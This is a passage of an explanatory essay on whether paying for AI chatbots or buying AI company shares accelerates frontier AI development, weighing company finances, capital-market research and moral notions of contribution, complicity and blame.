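# The moral responsibility of consumers and investors for speeding up AI

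## The question and the money behind AI development

Some people who think companies are developing artificial intelligence (AI) too fast also help fund it. Take a schoolteacher who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, because it saves her hours of lesson planning. Her retirement savings are in an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a published list, so she can't choose which companies she invests in. She has also read enough about advanced AI to worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and she would like AI companies to slow down.

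Does her money make advanced AI arrive sooner? If so, is she responsible for that and for any harm that results? And could she make up for it with a donation, say to AI safety researchers? Economics can help answer the first question, but only roughly. The other two are moral questions, which even complete knowledge of OpenAI's finances wouldn't settle.

AI acceleration means making more capable AI systems arrive sooner than they otherwise would. Suppose OpenAI would have released a certain system in June, and extra money lets it release the system in May. The money has accelerated AI by a month, unless a competitor would have released an equally capable system in May anyway. In that case, the money has sped up OpenAI but not the field as a whole. So a company can take in a great deal of money without accelerating AI. Whether acceleration causes harm is a separate question, since people can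 agree that a payment brought a system forward by a month and still disagree about whether the earlier release made anything worse.

### From forum posts to a stock-market listing

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month in early 2023, and people worried about AI risk were soon arguing on online forums about whether to buy it. Those who favoured a boycott pointed out that subscribers were paying perhaps the most advanced AI company to improve its AI, and that a warning about AI might be more persuasive from someone who had given up the product. Others replied that one subscription made little or no difference, and that the tool might help users understand AI, or earn more and give the extra away. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, donated money that year to offset his subscription.

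By 2026 the argument had reached a much larger public. A campaign called QuitGPT asked ChatGPT's customers to cancel, and in November Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, sold shares to the public for the first time. This was the first such sale by a major developer of frontier models, according to the Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had already listed in January, according to the research institute Epoch AI. SpaceX, which builds AI as well as rockets, had listed in June.

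### Where the money comes from

Customers are the source of money that the teacher knows best. They paid OpenAI $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to the figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The teacher paid $60 of that quarter's revenue, or six billionths of it.

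Anthropic relies more on businesses. It earned $16.96 billion in the same quarter, and five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, as Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report. (The two companies count revenue differently, so nobody should read the figures as a league table.)

Revenue does not cover OpenAI's costs, and Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit only in the spring of 2026. Private funding rounds, in which an unlisted company sells new shares to investors it chooses, have filled the gap. OpenAI's round of March 2026 brought in commitments of $122 billion, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). Amazon committed $50 billion, but provided only $15 billion at the start and made the rest conditional. Individuals investing through their banks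 supplied about $3 billion. Rounds this large are recent. Anthropic's first round, in May 2021, raised $124 million, and its round of May 2026 raised $65 billion, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026).

Large technology companies provide much of this private money and, unusually for investors, also sell to the AI companies they fund. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), and the two have promised up to $35 billion more on certain conditions. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on computing from Amazon and $114.5 billion from Google. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to business customers for a fee, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.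 Critics call such arrangements circular deals.

The teacher has a stake in frontier AI without having chosen one because her fund follows the S&P 500, a list of about 500 large American companies that includes Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. In CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026), the finance lecturer Marta Khomyn estimates that about 44% of such a fund depends on the success of AI. If the teacher has $50,000 in the fund, her exposure to AI is $22,000. This is not the amount of her savings that AI companies have received, which could be nothing.

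A company raises money in the primary market by selling new shares or bonds. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares and bonds among themselves, and the company receives nothing directly. Most trading on a stock exchange on an ordinary day is secondary. A company's first sale of shares to the public, its initial public offering or IPO, can combine the two. Of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's IPO, the company sold about 956 million at $83 each and existing holders sold the other 24 million, with each seller receiving the money for its own shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026).

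Companies that have been listed for years also sell new shares. In October 2026, Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion from new shares as it spent heavily on AI infrastructure, and Alphabet had enlarged its own offerings to $84.75 billion earlier that year, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). An index fund may therefore buy new shares one month and second-hand ones the next, and its investors will rarely know which. When Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 on December 21, 2026, every fund that copies the index had to plan to buy the stock, and their purchases could total billions of dollars, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). Almost all of that money would go to other investors, but the purchases might still help Anthropic indirectly, since a company with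 a higher share price can raise more from its next sale of new shares.

Lenders are the remaining source of money. AI companies, which for Khomyn include the big technology firms, had issued about $466 billion of bonds in 2026 by the time of Anthropic's filing, more than four times the previous year's pace. Some of the borrowing for frontier AI is indirect. Lenders fund a company created only for the deal, which buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. Hindustan Times reports that the first such deal raised $35 billion.

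According to Epoch AI, lenders appear willing to accept such terms because the AI company commits to years of payments and a more established firm carries part of the risk. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it can meet its commitments only if its revenue grows. Lenders to AI companies are therefore, in effect, relying on future subscribers for repayment.

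### What the money buys

The largest expense is computing power, which requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that about $2.38 billion of that went on serving paying customers. It estimates that free users took at most $640 million, and that training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion. The last figure is the most relevant to acceleration because it covers the training and research that produce the next models, while serving customers runs models that already exist.

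Across all its sales, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and partner fees. At that rate, a $20 subscription would leave about $13 for research, salaries and everything else. But the rate is an average, and most of the revenue comes from businesses. Among individual subscribers, someone who uses the chatbot all day for a flat fee will leave less than someone who opens it twice a week.

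OpenAI, by contrast, lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, on the adjusted measure that Gulf News cites, so it spent roughly $2.09 for each dollar from customers. Investors, lenders or money it had already raised covered slightly more than half of its spending.

In published accounts, staff cost less than computing power. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, MiniMax spent about 15% of its total on staff and 45% on computing power for research in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent about 23% on staff and 59% on computing power for research in the first half of that year. Epoch could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs, but the company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi.

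Investors' money is hard to trace to chips because Anthropic has spent very little of it. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it is hard to see what one more dollar from a shareholder would have bought that month. But Anthropic had also committed to buying computing power over many years, at a total cost far above what it held, and it listed computing infrastructure and hiring among the uses for the money from its public offering. Cash may speed up AI development well before it is spent, by letting a company sign bigger contracts. The accounts alone don't show how strong that effect is.

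### Causing, contributing, complicity and blame

Suppose, though, that the teacher's money does speed up AI, and that this is bad. People who discuss her case often switch between saying that she causes the harm, contributes to it, is complicit in it, and is to blame for it. These are different claims, as the example of a blocked drain shows.

To contribute to a harm is to add something to the process that produces it, whether or not the addition changes the outcome. Suppose a restaurant cook pours a vat of used frying oil down a shared drain every night, and the families upstairs rinse greasy pans into the same drain. The pipe blocks and the basement next door floods. The cook caused the flood, in the sense that it would not have happened without what he did. The families contributed to it because their fat is part of the blockage, even though the pipe would still have blocked without any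 one family's share.

The waiter pours no oil himself, but he knows where it goes and watches the street for the inspector while the cook pours it down the drain. Because he knowingly helps the cook, he is complicit, which means that he shares responsibility for a wrong committed mainly by someone else.

Blame is a separate matter. A person is blameworthy for something when she deserves criticism for it, which depends on what she knew or should have known, what else she could have done and what reasons she had. Suppose that on the night the pipe blocked, a new dishwasher poured the oil because the cook had assured him that the drain led to a grease tank. He caused the flood, but he is not to blame for it if he had no reason to doubt the cook. The waiter would deserve criticism for keeping watch even on a night when the pipe happened not to block.

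Few people would say that the teacher causes frontier AI, since the next model will be trained with or without her $20. Whether she contributes to it depends on where the money goes and what it changes. Complicity also requires that the people who run the company are doing wrong, and that paying them or owning a small part of the company makes her a party to it. Her worries about existential risk make her more blameworthy than a colleague who buys the same subscription and contributes just as much, but has never heard of that risk.

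## How paying for an AI product can speed up AI development

When the teacher pays for a chatbot, the company can spend part of her money on building the next one. It can also point to her payment, along with everyone else's, when it asks investors for more capital. One formula covers both effects:

D = s × (P − C) + K

D is the extra amount the company spends on development because of her payment. P is the payment, C is the cost of serving her, and s is the share of the remaining money that the company spends on development. K is any development spending that the company funds with capital it would not have raised without her. She knows only P, which is $20 a month. The other values have to come from company accounts and guesses about how companies decide what to spend.

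### A worked example

Suppose she pays Anthropic instead of OpenAI. Anthropic is the easier example because it has published detailed accounts, whereas OpenAI filed the papers for its stock market listing confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware.

Since Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after serving its customers, C is $3 if the teacher is an average customer, and she leaves the company with $17 before marketing and partner fees. Across all customers, the remainder was $13.91 billion in the first half of 2026. The $5.93 billion or more that went on computing power for training, research and internal use is 43% of that, so let s be 0.43. Let K be zero for now. Then:

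D = 0.43 × ($20 − $3) + $0 = about $7.30

The 43% figure leaves out researchers' salaries, which would raise it if they were included. It also counts routine office use of Claude, which has little to do with developing new models.

How much time does $7.30 buy? Anthropic was using about $33 million of computing power a day on training, research and internal work. If an extra $7.30 brought the next model forward in proportion, the model would arrive about a fiftieth of a second sooner. A year of payments would come to roughly a quarter of a second. (Whether anyone should care about so small an effect depends partly on thresholds and expected effects, which get their own section.)

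The weakest assumption is that Anthropic would divide an extra $20 the way it divides its average $20. Its accounts show how it divided all its money, but the teacher needs to know what it would do differently without hers. Anthropic books much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it told investors that this capacity "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". So her October payment probably doesn't change the October training budget, and it may sit in the bank. But if she and others keep paying, Anthropic will expect more revenue and may book more capacity for the following year. The $7.30 is best read as a rough long-run average for a steady customer.

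### Raising capital on the strength of revenue

K could be much larger than the direct effect. AI companies often quote run-rate revenue, roughly what they would earn in a year at the current pace. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews description quoted in Willison (2026). The teacher's $20 monthly subscription therefore adds $240 to the figure investors see.

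At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, according to Anews (2026), or roughly 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors valued the teacher's subscription at the same multiple as the rest of the revenue, it added $4,800 to the company's value. The new shares that Anthropic sold came to about 5.7% of its equity, so the company would have raised about $270 more in the offering because she subscribed, which is more than she pays in a year.

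There are good reasons to think $270 is too high. Investors pay for expected growth and profit, and they may expect less of either from a consumer on a flat fee than from a large business. A company that wants to raise a fixed sum can sell fewer shares when its share price rises, in which case it raises nothing extra. If Anthropic leaves the $270 in the bank, K is still zero, because K counts only what the company then spends on development. Anthropic would also get the $270 only once, when it sells the shares, whereas the $7.30 recurs every month.

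Still, investors respond to financial results. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week of hearing financial details at a company event. Market conditions also influence valuations. The range under discussion fell again, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, after the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% in one day, according to The Paypers (2026).

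OpenAI also uses revenue to attract capital. In October it told investors that growth had sped up since the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to one of Reuters' sources. In November it told them that quarterly revenue had risen nearly 50%, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Around the same time it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). Those investors could also judge the new model for themselves, so it is unclear how much of the $11 billion was due to the revenue figures.

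### Subscriptions and usage-based revenue

The teacher pays a flat fee, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much text or code the model reads and writes for them. In 2025, these usage-based sales brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

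Anews reports that in the first nine months of 2026, usage-based revenue was $24.2 billion higher than a year earlier and subscription revenue was $6.5 billion higher. Subscription revenue for all of 2025 was $789 million, so it must have been between $6.5 billion and $7.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Usage-based sales made up the rest of the $33.2 billion total.

| Anthropic's revenue | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
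|---|---|---|
| Usage-based | $3.8 billion | $26.0–26.7 billion |
| Subscriptions | $0.8 billion | $6.5–7.3 billion |
| Subscriptions as a share of the total | 17% | 20–22% |

Individuals probably supply less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, because companies also buy subscriptions for their staff. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says businesses supply roughly 80%.

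OpenAI relies more on individual customers for its revenue than Anthropic does. Business customers didn't provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue until the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). That leaves a little under $5 billion for the quarter from everyone else, including advertisers. The two companies' revenue breakdowns aren't exactly comparable, since one sorts revenue by how customers pay and the other by who they are. But if every individual subscriber to both companies cancelled, OpenAI would lose a much larger share of its revenue than Anthropic would.

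### Free accounts, heavy use and use at work

If the teacher moves to a free account, P drops to zero while C stays above zero, so every question she asks costs the company money. The upper estimate from Tom's Hardware of what free access costs Anthropic rose more than fivefold in a year. As far as direct payments go, a subscriber who downgrades and keeps chatting leaves the company worse off than one who stops using the product.

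But free users can be worth something to a company in other ways. OpenAI shows advertisements on its free and Go plans, and the ads are earning $1 billion a year at the current rate, according to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*. With about a billion people using ChatGPT each week, that is about a dollar per person per year. Free users are also potential subscribers, and OpenAI told investors how many customers pay and what share of weekly users they make up. If a company trains on the teacher's conversations, she may help improve its next model without paying anything. The formula leaves out this contribution because D counts only money.

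Someone who uses a flat-fee product heavily can also cost the company more than she pays. If a subscriber runs the chatbot all day and costs $35 a month to serve, P − C is minus $15, so her subscription reduces the money available for development. Her $20 a month still adds $240 to run-rate revenue, and investors may not notice the loss unless enough customers like her lower the company's margins. She may not be able to do this for long. The analyst Morningstar interviewed expects the subscription to disappear as Anthropic moves towards charging by use, and a company that charges by use can set its prices so that heavy users are profitable.

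Many people use these products most at work, where they have the least say over the bill. By September 2026, Anthropic's business customers were spending about $900 for every $100 the same customers had spent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Suppose the teacher cancels her $20 subscription and plans her lessons on a school account that charges by use. The school's bill goes up, possibly by more than $20 if she uses it a lot. If the school buys Claude through Amazon or Google, part of its money goes to another AI developer, since those two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of such sales in 2025.

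An employee who persuades her employer to use less AI can therefore have a bigger effect than by cancelling her own plan. Employers were already looking for savings in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) pointed out that cuts by business customers could weaken Anthropic's revenue just as it prepared to sell shares.

### The companies are not short of money

In forum arguments in 2023, several people dismissed the worry about subscriptions, arguing that OpenAI already had all the money it could use. If they were right, another $20 would change neither what the company spends nor what it can raise, so s and K would both be close to zero.

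The objection looks strong for Anthropic. At the end of June 2026, it had more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It earned more than $1 billion in interest on that cash in six months, Muppidi and Hirsch report. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. Anthropic did delay training a powerful new model, but because of security concerns, not a lack of funds.

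By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The roughly $79 billion from its share sale would cover the approximately $70 billion due within twelve months. But about $447.5 billion falls due before December 2030, according to *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026). Most of that will have to come from customers, and Understanding AI estimates that annual revenue must reach the hundreds of billions of dollars.

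Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast quoted by Hindustan Times that if growth came a year later than he expected, "then you go bankrupt". A chief executive who believes that will sign smaller contracts when revenue disappoints than when it doesn't. The objection is therefore wrong about the contracts that set the training budget for 2028, though it is roughly right about this month's budget.

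It is weaker still for OpenAI, whose operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to PYMNTS. The $11 billion it raised in November would cover about one such quarter. A defender could fairly reply that investors would probably cover the teacher's $20 if she left, as they have always covered OpenAI's losses. But they do so because they expect a great many people to pay eventually, and they would have much less reason to if customers were leaving in large numbers.

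### Profitable products and the urge to race

Another suggestion from 2023 was that subscription revenue might slow a company down by making it a little more cautious. The reasoning was that if GPT-4 was already earning billions, OpenAI would have little reason to risk billions more, and possibly a safety disaster, to train GPT-5 quickly.

It was a reasonable guess at the time, but the figures since then give it little support. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, and it lost $21 billion that year, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 329%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports. In the quarter after its first operating profit, Anthropic rented $5 billion of computing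 power at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and went back to an operating loss. (A $2 billion accounting charge for matching donations contributed to the loss.)

Anthropic spent almost four times as much on computing power in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier. This spending fell from 201% of revenue to 55% because revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period.

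Anthropic's stated plans are mixed. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment and to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. But the blogger thezvi, who read the whole prospectus, thinks the core of the business plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone, beyond letting outside evaluators in. If he is right, Anthropic's profits make it more able to slow down, but competition leaves it little reason to do so.

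A poorer Anthropic or OpenAI might have raced even harder. Perhaps a company close to failure would release models more recklessly, but it would also have less money to train them. Paying for a subscription would therefore slow a company down only if relieving the financial pressure slowed it more than the extra money sped it up.

### Scarce computing power

One objection is that customers use chips that the company could otherwise use for training. If so, a teacher who asks an AI product for a lesson plan slows development slightly each time.

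Serving customers has sometimes left Anthropic with fewer chips for training. In October 2025, Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic was running Claude on a million Amazon chips. Most of them served customers. Anthropic used some for training in the evening but paused the training during the day, when customers were busier. A year later, Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

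The problem with the objection is that the teacher pays more than it costs to serve her. If she uses $3 of computing power that would otherwise have gone to training, the company loses $3 of training now and has her $20 to spend later. Customers also haven't crowded out research so far. Serving them took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year before, even though sales had multiplied.

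How soon the company can turn her $20 into more computing power depends on the price it will pay. Capacity under long contracts takes a year or more to arrive, but a company can relieve a shortage within months by paying more for short-term capacity. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, about half its computing bill. Its revenue per dollar of computing and infrastructure costs fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, according to Sacra, and Anthropic blamed the fall in its margins on this expensive capacity.

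The shortage also supports the teacher's case in a way not mentioned in the forum arguments. If other customers are waiting for capacity, Anthropic can sell them what she frees up by cancelling, perhaps at a higher price, so her $20 makes almost no difference to revenue. This holds only while customers are waiting. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to its limit, and once no one is waiting, Anthropic loses the revenue from a cancelled subscription.

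When chips are scarce across the whole industry, each existing chip that Anthropic rents is one that somebody else goes without. One of its largest deals, worth up to $120.5 billion, is for Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, which also trains frontier models. If SpaceXAI would otherwise have used those chips to train its next model, the deal speeds up Anthropic but slows down SpaceXAI, and the field as a whole may move no faster. The teacher's money can speed up the whole field only if it helps pay for chips and data centres that nobody would otherwise have built, and those take years to build.

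## How buying shares can speed up AI development

The teacher's money goes to the company when she pays for its chatbot, but when she buys a share, it does so only if she buys in the primary market, where the company sells new shares. In the secondary market, her money goes to the investor who sells her the share. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, investors could buy in the primary market one day and in the secondary market the next.

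### Ten shares of Anthropic

Suppose the teacher had asked for ten shares in the offering at $83 each. She could have, because Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Anthropic itself was selling nearly all the shares, so up to $830 of her money would have gone to the company, minus the banks' fees.

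Suppose she had instead waited and bought ten shares at the end of the first day's trading, when the price was $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). She would have paid $971.70, and Anthropic would have received none of it. The seller might have been someone who had bought the shares at $83 each and made about $142.

Later changes in the share price don't affect how much money a company has already raised by selling shares. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June at $135 a share. Investors then gained and lost a great deal of money as the price rose above $200, fell to about $108 and returned to near $135 by November.

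Even buying shares in an offering, rather than on the exchange, may not increase funding for AI development if there are more buyers than shares. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* that orders had reached nearly seven times the supply three days before trading began. If the teacher hadn't ordered her ten shares, somebody else would have bought them, and Anthropic would have received the same $830.

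Her order might still have mattered slightly, because strong demand improved the terms for the sellers. Anthropic and its existing holders had planned to sell 825 million shares for at most $78 each, or $64.4 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, Bloomberg News reports*. They sold 980 million at $83, or about $81.3 billion. If everyone who placed an order gets credit for the extra $17 billion in proportion to the size of their order, an $830 order brought in about $31. That probably overstates the teacher's effect, because bankers setting a price give more weight to a large investor like the investment firm Altimeter Capital, which asked for $5 billion of stock, than to someone who wants ten shares.

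The banks running the sale also had an option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic at $83. Anthropic (2026) announced the day after trading began that the banks had used all of it, which brought the company a further $12.2 billion. Banks have little reason to use this kind of option if the price falls below $83, because they can buy the shares more cheaply on the exchange. So although people who bought on the first day paid other investors rather than Anthropic, they helped keep the price high enough to make the option worth using. Demand was so high, though, that the banks would almost certainly have used it even if any one of these people had not bought shares.

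The investor whom the teacher displaced still has his $830, and he may well spend it on Anthropic shares once trading begins. In an oversubscribed offering, then, much of a small buyer's effect may come through the share price, as it does when she buys on the exchange.

### What a company gains from a higher share price

A company can benefit from a high share price even when other people are trading the shares. If it sells new shares, it gets more for each one. Meta hoped to raise $95 billion, and a price 1% higher would bring in $950 million more for the same number of shares. A company that buys a start-up with its own stock, or pays its engineers partly in stock, hands over fewer shares when the price is high. Lenders may also charge it less interest, because a company that investors value highly could sell shares to repay them.

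Falling prices have the opposite effect. Before Anthropic's listing, several AI infrastructure companies postponed theirs as interest rates rose and investors sold off AI companies' shares and bonds, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO demand exceeds available shares multiple times*. Investors who sold one company's shares probably made it harder for others to raise money.

For the sale of new shares, a short formula gives the size of the effect:

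E = M × X × f

E is the extra money the company raises, and X is the amount the investor spends on existing shares. M, the multiplier, is the number of dollars each dollar of buying adds to the company's total market value. The company doesn't receive that added value, but it can turn some of it into cash by selling new shares. The fraction f is the number of new shares it sells divided by the number of existing shares.

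If the teacher spends $972 on Anthropic shares and the company later sells new shares equal to 5% of the existing ones, E is about $49 when M is 1 and about $2.40 when M is 0.05. Economists disagree about M by at least the range from 0.05 to 1. If the company sells no shares while the price effect lasts, E is zero.

### A small effect on the cost of capital

The case for a small effect comes from research on ethical investing. If some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, others have to hold more of them, which they will do only at a lower price. The lower price raises the new holders' expected return and therefore the company's cost of capital, so fewer of its projects are worth funding. Caldecott, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *How sustainable finance creates impact*, list the cost of capital first among the ways investors can change what companies do.

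Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large this effect should be if investors care only about risk and return, apart from those who refuse to hold certain shares. Their approximation is:

Δ ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

Δ is the rise in the shunned companies' cost of capital relative to other companies'. MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. Berk and van Binsbergen set it at 6%. V is the shunned companies' share of the stock market. γ is the fraction of investors' money that belongs to those who refuse to hold the shunned shares. ρ is the correlation between the returns on shunned shares and on other shares, and it equals 1 if they always move together.

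The estimated effects are small mainly because shares mostly rise and fall together. An investor can therefore replace some of her other shares with shares that others shun without taking on much extra risk, so a tiny discount is enough to persuade her. At a correlation of 0.93, the term (1 − ρ²) reduces the effect by 86%.

| Shunned companies | V | γ | ρ | Rise in cost of capital, in basis points |
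|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those outside FTSE4Good, an index with social and environmental standards | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Those that no socially conscious fund held | 18% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Those outside FTSE4Good, with many more investors taking part | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | about 11 |
| Companies that depend on AI (illustration) | 44% | 2% | 0.80 | 1.9 |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The first three rows come from Berk and van Binsbergen. The last applies their formula to AI, using Khomyn's estimate that 44% of an S&P 500 fund depends on AI. The correlation in that row is a guess. On those figures, if investors holding 2% of all invested money sold their AI shares, a $10 billion data centre would have to earn about $1.9 million more a year to be worth building. It is hard to imagine a company cancelling the project over that. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude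 that the effect is too small to meaningfully change real investment decisions.

They also checked the result against share prices. When a company joined FTSE4Good, its price rose by 0.24%, too little to distinguish from zero. But this is weak evidence about the multiplier, because we would expect a small, uncertain rise whether it was 1 or close to zero. All the index funds of this kind together held about $200 billion in a $50 trillion market. Even if every one of them had followed FTSE4Good, they would have owned only about half a per cent of each company in it. With a multiplier of 1, their buying would have raised the price by about half a per cent.

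### A large effect on prices

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) argues that buying shares raises prices far more than standard theory implies. The argument starts from the fact that much of the money in the stock market is in funds with rules about what they may hold.

Suppose one fund owns every share in the market. It holds $80 in shares and $20 in bonds, and its rules require it to keep 80% in shares. Someone sells $1 of bonds and puts the dollar into the fund. The manager tries to buy 80 cents' worth of shares, but nobody else has any to sell, so the price rises until the shares are worth $84 and the fund's $21 in bonds and cash is 20% of its total. The attempt to buy 80 cents' worth of shares has added $4 to the value of the market, so M, the increase in market value per dollar of attempted purchases, is 5.

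Real markets have many funds, some of which will sell when prices rise, so the multiplier has to be estimated from data. This is hard because purchases move prices, but prices also influence what people buy. Gabaix and Koijen therefore looked at how prices responded when large groups of investors bought or sold amounts that general market conditions didn't explain. In American data from 1993 to 2018, each dollar moved from bonds into shares raised the value of the whole market by about $5.

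Standard models imply that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the market's value by 5 to 10 cents, according to *Granular Instrumental Variables* (2026), a paper on the statistical method behind Gabaix and Koijen's estimate of this effect. Many economists expect less. Before publishing, Gabaix and Koijen asked 192 people on Twitter and 102 connected with an online finance seminar what would happen if a fund moved $1 billion from bonds into shares. The median answer in both groups was that the market's value wouldn't change.

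The multiplier is smaller for a single company, because an investor who finds Anthropic too expensive can buy Alphabet instead, while one who finds all shares too expensive has to buy something quite different, such as bonds. Gabaix and Koijen take 1 as a fair summary of the studies they collected, most of which found multipliers between 0.3 and 2.5. At a multiplier of 1, buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 1%. Other researchers' estimates for the whole market are mostly lower than 5, and one study of American dividend payments found 1.5 to 2.3.

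How long the effect lasts matters as much as its size, since a company gains only if it raises money before the effect disappears. In an example from Bouchaud's *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), a purchase adds $25 to a company's market value on the day for every dollar spent. Most of that soon fades, and he estimates that about $1 lasts. *Residual Supply and the Price of Risk Absorption* (2026) examined shares that funds had to sell because their investors were withdrawing money, and found that prices fell and then partly recovered. In one of the studies that Gabaix and Koijen cite, recovery took six to nine quarters.

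### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from a difference in units. Gabaix and Koijen measure the change in a share's price, while Berk and van Binsbergen measure the change in its yearly return. Dividing the price change by the share's duration, which is roughly the average number of years until its payments to shareholders, converts it to a change in yearly return. Suppose investors sell 2% of a company's shares, the multiplier is 1 and the duration is 25 years. The price falls by 2%, and the cost of capital rises by 2% divided by 25, or 8 basis points. Even after this conversion, the effect is about 18 times the 0.44 basis points in the table.

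The rest of the gap comes from a real disagreement about who is on the other side of the trade. Berk and van Binsbergen assume that every investor who hasn't ruled out owning the shares would buy more of them for a slightly better return. In Gabaix and Koijen's account, many of those investors are funds whose rules stop them from doing so, and the hedge funds that might buy instead are too small. Gabaix and Koijen also study a different decision, moving money from bonds into shares. Their multiplier of 5 applies to that decision and not to swapping AI shares for other shares, which are more similar investments.

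For deciding whether to own shares in a particular company, a multiplier near 1 looks like a better guess than the figure of 0.44 basis points, because it comes from actual trades rather than a model of how investors ought to behave. Neither figure measures what a company does with a higher share price, which depends on its plans.

### Selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares

In *Ethical AI investments?*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, someone who had sold shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta asked whether any AI investment was ethical. One commenter estimated how such a sale affects Microsoft, whose shares then cost about $300.

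The commenter first argued that buying Microsoft shares can't make Microsoft richer by more than the amount of the purchase. If a $1,000 purchase made Microsoft more than $1,000 richer, Microsoft could profit by buying its own shares, and it would keep doing so until the opportunity had gone. Another commenter said that buying $1 of stock can give Microsoft at most $1, which happens if Microsoft is the seller. This limit fits the formula above. With a multiplier of 1, E is larger than X only if a company sells more new shares than it already has.

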